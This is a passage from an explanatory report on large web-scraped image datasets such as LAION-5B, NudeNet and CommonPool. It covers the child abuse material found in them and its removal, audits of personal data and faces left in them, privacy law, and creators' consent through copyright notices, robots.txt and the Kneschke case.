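In its reply to the Stanford findings, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contain only links to content on the public web, not images. The Stanford report also made this distinction. It said that having a LAION-5B dataset "populated even in late 2023", meaning that the user has run the script that downloads the images, implies having thousands of illegal images.

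People who ran the script to download the listed images have abuse images on their hard disks, usually without knowing it, while those who saved only the list have addresses, some of which led to such images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" has CSAM, unless they took extraordinary measures to prevent it.

Few people download all 5.85 billion pictures, but the risk of smaller downloads can be estimated from the 1,008 validated images, a rate of about one in 5.8 million. A random sample of 400 million pictures would be expected to contain about 69 of them, and a sample of 12 million about two. Even a sample of one million would have roughly a 16 percent chance of including at least one. These estimates are rough, because the Stanford count is too low and a careful user who first removed everything sexually explicit would face a lower risk. They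 still show why LAION's preferred figure, that the links made up 0.000017 percent of the dataset, gives little comfort to a university that holds a copy, because the legal question is whether an illegal image is present, whatever its share of the total.

It is unclear how the law would treat such a university. Thiel pointed out that the existing rules were written with online platforms and deliberate collectors in mind, and nobody is sure how they apply to someone who has unknowingly downloaded a thousand illegal images among billions. The legal status of the links alone is also unclear. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, once wrote in a public chat that distributing a link to such an image could probably count as illegal. Vencu added that LAION had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*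 (2024) reprinted the exchange, and its earlier story traced LAION's awareness of the problem back to 2021.

In 2025 Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer who had stored an AI training dataset on Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. The dataset was widely used and came from an academic file-sharing site. Russo reported it to a child-safety organization, which eventually led to its removal, but he was still locked out of his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

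### The takedown and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took down LAION-5B, LAION-400M and the derivative datasets it knew of on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. It called the removal a temporary precaution. It also mentioned a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner and noted that the European Union's privacy law requires the immediate deletion of such data.

LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the study from Bloomberg journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It contrasts this with computer security, where researchers normally warn a product's maker privately and allow time for a repair. The complaint is fair, since the links stayed available in the meantime. But the outsider who first approached Stanford had reportedly failed to get anyone to act. Thiel did not say whom that person had contacted.

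Thiel's main criticism of LAION is that the problem was largely preventable. LAION had built its own filter, using CLIP and a list of unwanted terms. Thiel argued that if LAION had worked with a child-protection organization while collecting the data, it could have removed every image already known to that organization. LAION now says that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and it recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain hash lists from expert organizations.

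Removing links to abuse images from a dataset that is already public is difficult because the platforms that host datasets keep a public history of every change. Deleting only those few thousand links would leave a record of exactly which ones had gone, and that record would serve as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other pairs at the same time, so that nobody can identify the illegal links by comparing the two versions. People who hold old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without downloading the whole dataset again or learning which pairs were illegal.

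LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. The Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had together supplied about 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel had supplied 3,114 more. LAION compared these with hashes of the dataset's images that it already had from an earlier project, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links in all, fewer than the 2,861 total matches, so the lists must have overlapped.

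Re-LAION-5B has two versions. Re-LAION-5B research leaves out the matched links and a further 1.1 percent of the original that filters marked as suspicious. Re-LAION-5B research-safe leaves out about 3 percent, including most sexual content. The wider cuts may also have removed some abuse images that nobody had identified, but there is no way to count them. To get either version, users must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. By June 2026, the old dataset's address on Hugging Face led to a research-safe version, for which LAION asks users to share their contact details.

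LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. LAION is partly right, since many of those links were probably already dead and nobody who spoke of many thousands had counted them. But the bound covers only material that the two charities had identified by July 2024. LAION also matched exact files, so a known image that someone had resized or saved again would have a different fingerprint and go undetected. Stanford, which used perceptual matching, had already listed 3,226 suspected images, about a thousand more than LAION's upper bound, though some were surely false alarms. Only 1,714 of LAION's matches came from Thiel's 3,114 hashes. If that list described images found in LAION-5B, as its length suggests, exact matching missed close to half of them. The number of abuse images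 that LAION-5B once linked to therefore remains unknown, and a figure in the low thousands seems the most reasonable guess.

Re-LAION-5B also does not affect copies of the original dataset that people downloaded before the takedown. LAION urged everyone to delete or clean these copies, but it cannot check who did.

### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build tools for detecting nudity. Unlike LAION's datasets, which link to images, it contains the image files themselves. The images came from social media, image hosting services and pornographic websites. Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share large files, began offering it for download in June 2019.

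In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that image matching and staff review had found nearly 680 images known or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful material, involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. The check did not look for abuse images that were new to the Centre, so the true number may be higher. Academic Torrents stopped offering the images after the Centre sent it a removal notice.

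That is about one image in a thousand. Even if only the 120 images of known victims count, the rate is about a thousand times the rate of validated images in LAION-5B. The two checks used different methods, so the comparison is loose, but a large difference is unsurprising because NudeNet's makers sought out pictures of naked people and took them from places where nobody had verified the age or consent of the people shown.

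Moderators use nudity detectors to keep explicit pictures off websites, partly to protect children. Developers collect explicit pictures in bulk to train these detectors, and this collection included pictures of abused children. Russo lost those accounts when Google's checks for abuse images flagged a dataset for training such detectors, which appears from its description to have been NudeNet.

The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset itself and 29 had relied on the classifier. The Centre does not say how it chose the 50, but if they were typical, about 65 research projects worked with the images directly, and the researchers may well have had illegal images on their machines without knowing. The 29 projects that relied on the classifier did not need the images themselves,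 but their results depend on a tool trained on them. The Centre wants research ethics boards to ask where the data for an AI project comes from and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out.

### What companies find in their own data

Companies' private training data may well contain abuse images too. In January 2026, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Amazon had sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports during 2025 about suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI. Amazon said it removed the material before training. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

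Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that many people mistook the rise in reports for a surge in AI-generated images because the reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies may tick for several different reasons. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025. All of Amazon's reports came from hash matches against known images of real victims, and none concerned AI-generated images.

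The reports are also not a count of abuse images in Amazon's data. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which yields "a high percentage of false positives". LAION, by contrast, used exact matching. A loose threshold is sensible for a company that only wants to keep illegal pictures out of its models, but it works badly for the people who receive the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, said that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from, which left investigators with nothing to follow up. Amazon said that it does not have those details because of how it obtains the data.

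Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had scanned their training data, found potential abuse images and reported them. Meta and Anthropic said they scan theirs, and Anthropic said it had found nothing to report. McNulty said the other companies' reports were few but usable. Outsiders cannot tell how often abuse images appear in the data that companies collect privately, or how many the companies' scans miss.

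### Removing the pictures and what models learn

People give two reasons for removing abuse images from training data. One is the victims' interests, which every removal serves, whatever a model would have learned from the image. The other is that image generators can produce new abuse images, though the benefit of removal is less certain here. According to the Stanford report, the abuse images in LAION-5B probably had some influence on models, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can combine things it learned from separate legal pictures. The report identified repeated copies of the same image as a greater concern, since these reinforce the likeness of a specific victim.

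Thiel concluded that removing a few thousand links would not be enough and that such datasets needed rebuilding. One option was to leave out pictures of children, and PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* notes that the Stanford report raised doubts about using even harmless ones. In 2026 Ana-Maria Cretu of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, presented a study that tested this proposal. Her team evaluated more than twenty automatic methods for finding pictures that contain children, and these detected about 94 percent of them (Koltermann 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*). In a dataset with 100 million such pictures, missing 6 percent would leave six million.

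The team then trained image generators from scratch, with and without the filtering. They could not lawfully test for abuse images, so they instead measured how readily each model drew children wearing glasses. Filtering made this somewhat harder but gave only limited protection. It also changed other things the models learned. When asked for a picture of a mother, the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby, while the filtered ones drew a noticeably older woman and no baby. The study supports treating the removal of children's pictures as one safeguard among several. It does not weaken the case for hash matching, which protects the people in the pictures even if it leaves a model's abilities unchanged.

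A court may soon have to consider what a company owes a person when images of their abuse end up in its training data. On 26 August 2026 the survivor mentioned earlier filed a proposed class action against xAI, as Jane Doe 1, in a federal court in California. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the complaint accuses xAI of training its chatbot Grok on abuse images and on Grok's own output, including new abuse images. It also alleges that Grok used images of the plaintiff's abuse to produce new ones, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified.

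These are allegations, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. The claim about training may be difficult to prove because xAI's training data is closed, so outside researchers cannot examine it as Thiel's team examined LAION-5B. The complaint also alleges that Grok was designed to alter real photographs of identifiable people, and a new image of the plaintiff could have come from a photograph that a user supplied rather than from the training data.

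The suit relies on Masha's Law, a US statute that lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. It also asks the court to order the destruction of any illegal material that xAI holds. According to the Star, it is at least the second class action over abuse images made with Grok. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought an earlier one, which now has more plaintiffs and also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant.

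## Consent and privacy of the people in the pictures

Many of the people in web-scraped datasets appear in ordinary photographs that show nothing illegal or explicit. They may still have a complaint, because nobody asked them. Researchers who photograph volunteers normally seek informed consent, meaning that each person understands beforehand what the researchers will do with the picture and agrees while free to refuse. The volunteers in the Chicago Face Database gave this consent, but LAION and the DataComp team did not seek it from the people in their datasets.

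The usual defence of these datasets is that the pictures were already public. LAION's *Questions, answered*, a page of replies to common complaints, describes them as "simply indexes to the internet".

### Are public pictures free to use?

The defence has three premises:

1. The picture was on a web page that anyone could open.
2. People whose pictures are on open pages have given up any say in who uses them.
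3. Listing a picture in a dataset exposes the people in it no more than the web page did.

If all three are true, curators need nobody's consent. The argument came up on Hugging Face after a European user asked for the removal of LAION's datasets (alexjc, 2023, *Legal issue(s)*). Another user replied that LAION's data is "simply a copy of what freely exists on the Internet" and compared it to Wikipedia and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The first user answered that editors check Wikipedia and that the Wayback Machine lets people ask for removal.

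Some pictures in these datasets were not fully public. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), LAION-5B contained a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results. Hong and colleagues traced 0.4 percent of their CommonPool sample to a single website that now shows visitors a login page, which would be about 50 million image-text pairs in the full dataset. They could not tell whether the site added the login before or after the scrape.

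The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects the second premise. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people share information in particular settings, each with its own norms about what may be passed on and to whom. A use that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, summarises the theory as holding that being in a public place does not mean that "anything goes".

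To judge a case, one describes the flow of information by five features. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* lists them as the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the condition under which it passes from sender to recipient. *Privacy*, from the social research textbook Bit by Bit, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records. Many patients would not mind if the records went to another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. Only the recipient and the conditions differ between the two cases.

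The third premise leaves out what lawyers call practical obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is accessible but scattered and hard to find. A family blog, for example, may be open to everyone but have only twenty readers. LAION's public search page let anyone find pictures among the dataset's 5.85 billion by typing a description. LAION argued that the page helped people find their own pictures and have them removed, but Hong and colleagues point out that it could also help someone gather information about another person. The page has since closed, but its code is still available, so anyone with a copy of the data can run the same search.

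### Four pictures

Curators can most easily justify including photographs of politicians at rallies. Politicians seek publicity, press photographers take the pictures for everyone to see, and any reader may comment on them. In a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs, Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 that mentioned well-known people, with Donald Trump named more than twice as often as anyone else. A politician may object to faked images, but has little reason to object to a dataset that includes a press photograph. A supporter holding a placard in the crowd has a stronger complaint, because that person's political opinion is now in a dataset although he or she never sought attention beyond the event.

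Web-scraped datasets are easiest to criticize when they include patients' clinical photographs. In September 2022 an artist known as Lapine searched LAION-5B with a recent photograph of herself and found two pictures that her surgeon had taken in 2013. The form she had signed limited their use to her medical records. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspects that someone then took the pictures from his files and put them online. She called it "the digital equivalent of receiving stolen property", according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). The pictures were public when Common Crawl's software reached them, but Lapine had not made them public. While checking her account, the reporters found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

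Holiday photographs are harder to judge. Suppose a man posts a picture of himself and five friends on a beach to a photo-sharing site. He chose to make it public, but his friends may not know it is there. All six would expect friends and a few strangers to see it. It is unclear whether they would accept its use to train an image generator, especially if he posted it in 2010, before such generators existed. The theory of contextual integrity depends on settled norms, and there are none here. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to medical pictures in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, and concede that clear guarantees are difficult because privacy depends on context. Curators could reasonably argue that a model which learns from the picture what a beach looks like reveals nothing about the six people in it. This argument is a better defence of the model than of the dataset, which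 gives every user the picture's web address and caption.

When a family blog publishes a child's photo, the parents may have agreed to it, but the child is too young to consent. The parents' consent covers the blog's readers, and it is difficult to extend it to AI developers when the parents did not foresee that use. The child may also live with the consequences for longer than anyone else in these examples.

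### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

In 2024, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch searched LAION-5B for photographs of children. It reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children in June (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and 190 of Australian children in July. By September, it had counted 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children in the images it found (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

One picture showed two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, ages and preschool in Perth, and Human Rights Watch did not find this information anywhere else online. A Brazilian picture showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and embedded data revealed both names and the exact location of the hospital. The pictures came from family blogs, schools and photographers the families had hired. Some had been online for ten years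 or more before LAION-5B existed.

These counts show that such pictures are in the dataset but not how common they are. The group says it reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of LAION-5B, which is fewer than 5,850 entries. If those entries had been a random sample, 190 photographs of Australian children would imply about 190 million in the whole dataset, or roughly seven for every person in Australia. The researchers must have looked where they expected to find children, so their count can't be scaled up to estimate the true total, though it is surely above 190, as they say.

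Human Rights Watch also argues that training on these pictures helps people make sexual fakes of other children, but its evidence for this is weaker. It cites about 50 girls in Melbourne and at least 85 in Brazil whose social media photographs others had turned into explicit fakes. The people who made the fakes took the pictures directly from the girls' profiles, so it made no difference whether LAION-5B contained them. The tools did learn from someone's photographs what children look like, but the CISPA study described earlier found that removing children from the training data gave only limited protection. The danger that a stranger will learn a child's name and preschool from a caption exists whether or not a model is trained on the picture.

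LAION confirmed that the pictures were in its dataset and promised to remove them, and the group later checked that they were missing from the new release. LAION disputed that models trained on its data can reproduce personal data exactly. That is hard to defend as a general claim, because Hong and colleagues cite research that recovered over a thousand training images from image generators. They note that typing in the original caption produced almost identical copies of some images. That research does not show whether any of these children's pictures can be recovered.

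### An audit of CommonPool

The best estimates of how much personal information a cleaned dataset still contains come from the 2025 audit of CommonPool. CommonPool's curators had warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they had set the download script to blur faces. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues used the default settings to download a version with 12.8 million pairs, a random thousandth of the dataset. About 21 percent of the links no longer worked. One program read text inside the pictures, and another, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio made many mistakes, so the auditors checked flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

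The auditors found credit cards with the cardholder's name and security code, passports from several countries, US driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. The paper gives no totals for these documents. The auditors also searched the pictures' text for words such as "curriculum vitae" and could still download 3,634 of the matching images. Of these, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They then searched for each person online, and for 168 of the documents they found a LinkedIn profile or news article that matched in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

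The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 documents found in it scale up to about 168,000. A count like this typically varies by chance by about its square root, here 13. The auditors allowed 32 in each direction, about two and a half times that, which gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of this range. It leaves out résumés that the word search missed and those of people with no public profile. If all 805 documents that did not look fake were real, the total would be about 800,000.

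Some of the résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children, and some gave contact details for referees, who had even less say over where the résumé ended up. Most came from sites that host other people's images, most often a Microsoft Bing image server (54 of the 168) and Pinterest (53), so in many cases the applicant may not have uploaded the picture. The auditors traced one social security number to a military document on a social media account in the person's own name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original would not have removed it.

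Cameras also write hidden data into photo files, and the download script extracts it automatically. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. The auditors re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6 percent. At that rate, about 29 million pictures in CommonPool may record exactly where they were taken.

### How the blurring missed 100 million faces

How well the default blurring protects people depends on the face detector's recall, the share of real faces that it finds:

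missed faces = (1 − recall) × all faces

On the curators' own test, their face detector found 90.5 percent of faces, compared with 93.8 percent for Amazon's commercial detector. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on a sample of CommonPool images and found faces in about 19 percent of them, which would be about 2.4 billion images in the full dataset. If the curators' detector missed 9.5 percent of those images, about 230 million would go unblurred. This estimate is crude because the 9.5 percent is a share of faces, and one image can contain several.

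To estimate how many images contained faces that the curators' detector had missed, the auditors took 100,000 random images and picked out the 1,445 in which Amazon's detector found a face and the curators' detector found none. They checked these by eye and found that 854 showed real human faces, 357 were drawings and 234 were false alarms. Scaled up to 12.8 billion images, this gives about 109 million images with missed faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million. The real number is probably higher, because the method cannot find faces that both detectors missed and leaves out pictures in which the curators' detector found one face but not another.

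Most of the missed faces were small, with bounding boxes under 400 square pixels, so many of these people would be hard to recognise from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 images also included a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. If the share showing young children holds across the full dataset, it has about six million unblurred pictures of them.

The face coordinates can also help someone extract faces. Because CommonPool is a list of links, its curators could not distribute blurred pictures and had to publish each face's position instead. A short program could use these positions to cut out every marked face rather than blur it. Anyone could get the same result by running a free face detector on the pictures, so the coordinates mainly save time and computing, though the saving is considerable for billions of images. The curators could have avoided the problem by dropping every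 picture in which they detected a face, but that would have removed about a quarter of the dataset.

Blurring faces by default seems worthwhile, because the DataComp team found that models trained with and without it performed about equally well on their benchmarks. However, a caption can still name the person.

### Pregnancy ultrasounds

Lohanimit and colleagues examined pregnancy scans in LAION-400M. These medical images often have the patient's name, the hospital and the date printed on them, and parents like to post them. In a survey of 117 pregnant women that the study cites, more than three quarters of those who shared scans on Facebook shared them with friends or family, which is fairly good evidence that they meant the scans for those people.

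The researchers trained a classifier on a purpose-built collection of scans and pictures that resemble them, and it was 97 percent accurate on a test set. They ran it on all of LAION-400M, where it flagged 1,364 images, and kept 833 after removing duplicates and checking by hand. They then used text-reading software and Presidio to look for personal details. Although the abstract refers to thousands of these, the paper's count is 1,193, or 677 without repeated images. Of the 677, 299 were dates or times, 228 names, 120 places and 30 phone numbers.

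The software's count of 228 names is probably too low. Two of the researchers checked 200 images by hand and found that only 62 percent of the names it reported were real, and that it had caught only 35 percent of the names present. At those rates, about 141 of the 228 names would be real, and the true total would be close to 400.

Some of the 833 pictures show ultrasound machines or book covers rather than a private person's scan. The word "stock" is also common in the captions of the two groups that show pregnant women, which suggests that many of those are commercial photographs of models. A better measure of the harm is the 191 images with at least one personal detail, of which 86 had more than one kind and 18 had all four. Baby shower invitations are the worst, because they can give the mother's name, an address, a date and a phone number. These numbers are small for a dataset of 414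 million pairs, but the study covered only one kind of document. Also, 531 of the 1,364 flagged images were duplicates, so deleting one entry may leave the same scan elsewhere in the data.

### Asking for removal

Curators often offer removal on request instead of seeking consent, so the data stays in unless the person objects. When a friend of Lapine's asked in LAION's public chat how to remove the clinical photographs, the LAION engineer Romain Beaumont replied that the best way was to ask the website that hosted them. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote, according to Ars Technica. Deleting the file there stops later downloads, but the website may not cooperate, and copies often exist elsewhere. The caption also stays in the dataset, and it can contain the most sensitive information. Hong and colleagues found a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed whose caption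 gave the child's full name and health condition.

LAION had a form for requests under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In 2022 it accepted a request only if the picture was linked to identifying data such as a name, phone number or address, according to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*. Lapine's pictures were not linked to such data, so a request from her was unlikely to succeed. LAION now accepts a request if the person appears in the picture. It promises to remove verified entries from the data it controls and from future releases, but not from old copies.

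It is difficult to judge from outside how well the process has worked. A user called alexjc, who claimed to be in the dataset, wrote that neither LAION nor Hugging Face had made a real effort to find the entries or even asked for their identifiers. A LAION member closed the discussion, and alexjc protested that the matter was not resolved. This is one side's account, and LAION later removed the entries for the children whom Human Rights Watch had identified. An organisation with a press office may get a better response than a private person.

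The larger difficulty is that people must first learn they are in a dataset. Lapine had to upload a photograph of her face to a search site to find out. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer notices would not help much, because relying on notices assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She proposes rules for each setting that limit what websites may collect and share.

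Removing a picture from a dataset also leaves trained models unchanged. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, told Ars Technica that further training could reduce the influence of particular images on Stable Diffusion, but he offered no plan to do this for people like Lapine. Companies that accept removal requests may only filter what their products show. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses.

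### What the law counts as public

European and American law differ most on whether public data is free to use. The table follows the legal analysis by Hong and colleagues, two of whom work at a law school.

| | European Union (GDPR) | California (CCPA) | Oregon (OCPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone handling personal data in the EU, and outsiders who offer services to people there or monitor them | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in yearly revenue | Organisations that handle the data of 100,000 or more Oregonians, including many non-profits since July 2025 |
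| Data already public | Covered | Exempt if the business reasonably believes that the person made it public, or if it comes from widely distributed media | Exempt on similar terms |
| Sensitive data, such as health | Forbidden without explicit consent or another exception | People can limit its use | Needs consent in advance |

In Europe, a curator needs a legal basis to use any identifiable face, even one from an open web page. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the curator's purpose against the rights and expectations of the people shown. Sensitive data also requires an exception. One exception covers facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which would apply to the politician at the rally but probably not to the supporter in the crowd or Lapine. Another covers scientific research, but only if the use is necessary and the researchers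 protect the people concerned.

In the two American states, the outcome depends on who published the picture. The man who posted the beach photograph made his own face public, but his five friends did not. Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper cannot tell these cases apart, so nobody who uses CommonPool can reasonably believe that the people in it chose to make their pictures public. This is a strong argument against exempting the whole dataset but a weaker one against exempting parts of it, and Hong and colleagues accept that news photographs and public social media posts could be exempt. They also say that Oregon requires consent for all data about children, whatever the source, which does not fit well with their statement that Oregon's definition of personal data excludes public data. These are their interpretations of the statutes, and a court could disagree.

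Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web to build a face recognition service, and European regulators fined it millions of dollars under the GDPR, although it is an American company. The parallel with LAION is imperfect, because Clearview's product is meant to identify people and an image-text dataset is not. Makers of several academic face datasets, which are closer to Clearview's, withdrew them after criticism.

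On 28 July 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, urged schools to review how they share photographs. In the first three months of the year it had received more than 100 reports about anonymous accounts that misused images from schools' websites and social media pages, often to make sexual fakes with AI. The government published a draft Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026 and expected to finish it later in the year. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) calls for the code to explicitly ban scraping children's photographs for AI training. Parents would then not need to find each picture and ask for its deletion.

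## Consent and pay of the people who made the pictures

A photographer who finds her work in LAION-5B may want four things from the people who use it: a request for permission, credit, payment, and protection against models that imitate her or take her customers. Different creators care about different ones. An amateur who gives pictures away may ask only for credit. A stock photographer, who licenses pictures through an agency, may care mostly about pay. An illustrator known for a particular style might refuse permission at any price.

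### Copyright, licences, terms and consent

Copyright settles only part of this. US law automatically protects any original work in tangible form, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, so the photographer held the copyright in the bakery's photograph from the moment she took it. The licence she then sold the bakery lets it show the picture on its website but gives nobody else any rights. The company that hosts the website may forbid automated downloads in its terms of service, its rules for visitors. A curator can't tell from any of this whether the photographer agreed to AI training. Lee and colleagues call that permission "data consent", whatever form it takes.

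A site's terms on scraping are only indirect evidence of what creators want. The site may ban bots to save bandwidth or protect its own business even when a photographer would not mind, or allow them when the photographer objects.

### An audit of owners' wishes in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues searched part of CommonPool for signs of what the pictures' owners had asked for. They took 128 million image-text pairs, 1% of the dataset, and kept the 63 million with English captions. About 47.7 million of those pictures could still be downloaded. They looked for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the pictures, and in the copyright field of each file's metadata.

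They found a notice for 1.22 million pictures, or 2.55 percent of those they could download. About 1.09 million had one in the hidden data, 98,555 in the caption and 38,697 in the visible text. These counts add up to barely more than the total, so hardly any picture had a notice in two places. A curator who checked only captions would have missed more than nine in ten of the pictures with notices.

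Multiplying by 100 gives about 122 million English pairs with notices in the full dataset, not counting pairs in other languages or those with dead links. If all 12.8 billion pairs carried notices at the same rate, the total would be about 325 million.

Neither number is a total of the copyrighted pictures in CommonPool, since a photograph is protected without a notice and most of the photographs probably belong to somebody. A notice matters because it means a user can hardly claim not to have known. Some notices permit reuse. The auditors' search also matched Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on certain conditions. All six of these licences require credit, but CommonPool's table has no column for the creator's name.

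Watermarks are much more common. The auditors looked through 955 random CommonPool pictures and found a watermark on 106 of them, or 11.1 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error in such a sample is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Watermarks appeared in 11.1 percent of the 955 pictures sampled. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 9 and 13 percent, or 1.2 to 1.7 billion pictures in the full dataset. Some of these marks may be shop logos, because the auditors' description of a watermark, written as an instruction for the AI models they tested, included brand names in a corner of the picture.

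Curators cannot yet filter out watermarked pictures reliably. One detector scored 97 percent accuracy on a standard test set, but on the CommonPool sample it found only about half of the watermarks, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had none. The detectors tended to flag any text in a picture as a watermark. LAION-5B includes a watermark score for each picture to help users avoid watermarked ones. When the auditors checked the scores on 1,308 pictures, the standard cut-off caught 51 percent of the watermarked pictures, and two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

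The auditors also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures. About 60 percent of the pictures from these domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. Most of those terms do not mention AI, and only 3.2 percent of the pictures came from sites that unconditionally forbid both scraping and AI use. A third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use, so a university might be allowed to use them when a company is not.

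The top 50 domains supplied about 45 percent of CommonPool's downloadable English pictures, and 60 percent of those came from sites that forbid scraping. Such sites therefore supplied at least a quarter of all the downloadable English pictures (60 percent of 45 percent is 27 percent). The auditors did not read the terms of the many smaller sites that supplied the other 55 percent.

### Robots.txt and opt-out tools

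Website operators can also use robots.txt, a text file kept at a standard address on a site, to tell named bots which parts of the site they may open. The file cannot enforce these rules, so it works only on bots programmed to comply. Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, does comply.

Lee and colleagues retrieved the robots.txt files of sites that host pictures in a 12.8-million-pair subset of CommonPool. Files that named GPTBot, OpenAI's bot, covered 578,498 pictures, and 93 percent of those pictures were on sites that banned it entirely. The share was 89 percent for files that named CCBot, Common Crawl's bot, and zero for files that named Google's image search bot, although those sites kept that bot out of some sections. A few large hosts probably account for much of this, so the percentages do not describe website owners in general. They do suggest that some hosts want search engines to find their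 pictures but don't want AI companies to collect them.

These bans do little to protect pictures in CommonPool. By default, the script its users run does not identify itself as GPTBot, CCBot or any other named bot, so a site that bans only named bots lets it in. Among pictures whose hosts had a general rule for all bots, only 3.9 percent came from hosts that banned every bot.

About 314,000 pictures in the subset are on hosts that now ban CCBot completely. Common Crawl respects such bans, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added them after Common Crawl had archived their pages. If so, these owners have withdrawn their permission, but CommonPool still gives new users links to their pictures.

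Individual creators seldom control a robots.txt file, because their pictures usually sit on other people's sites. The company Spawning built them a search site, Have I Been Trained, where they could look for their work in LAION's data, and a register of objections for developers to honour. As with removal requests, creators must first learn that someone scraped their work. Lee and colleagues would therefore prefer an opt-in system, in which curators leave a picture out until its owner agrees, and a single recognised way to express that choice.

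### What a list of links leaves out

CommonPool, LAION-400M and LAION-5B record the address of each image file but not the address of the page that displayed it, and the two often differ. Suppose a photographer's website terms forbid using her pictures for AI, but her site's software stores the image files with a large cloud company for faster delivery. A dataset user who wants to respect her wishes finds only the cloud company's terms, which do not mention her.

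Of the pictures from the top 50 domains, 27 percent came from content delivery networks and 19 percent from website hosting services. For 47 percent of the pictures, the listed domain's terms specified no licence.

Releasing links also makes users responsible for following each site's terms, because they do the downloading. Lee and colleagues worry that users assume the curators have already dealt with consent, and recommend that curators also publish the address of the page where each picture appeared. That would help creators, but it could harm the people in the pictures, because a stranger could often find a name or a school on that page. Curators could avoid this by checking each page's terms and publishing only the result.

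### Kneschke v. LAION

Courts have examined LAION's method in a case about one photograph by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin. In early 2023 he found many of his pictures in LAION's data and asked LAION to remove them. LAION refused, saying it "only maintains a database containing links" to public image files, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Basic Tutorials, a German technology site, reported that he had found the pictures with Have I Been Trained and that LAION charged him a processing fee of about 900 euros.

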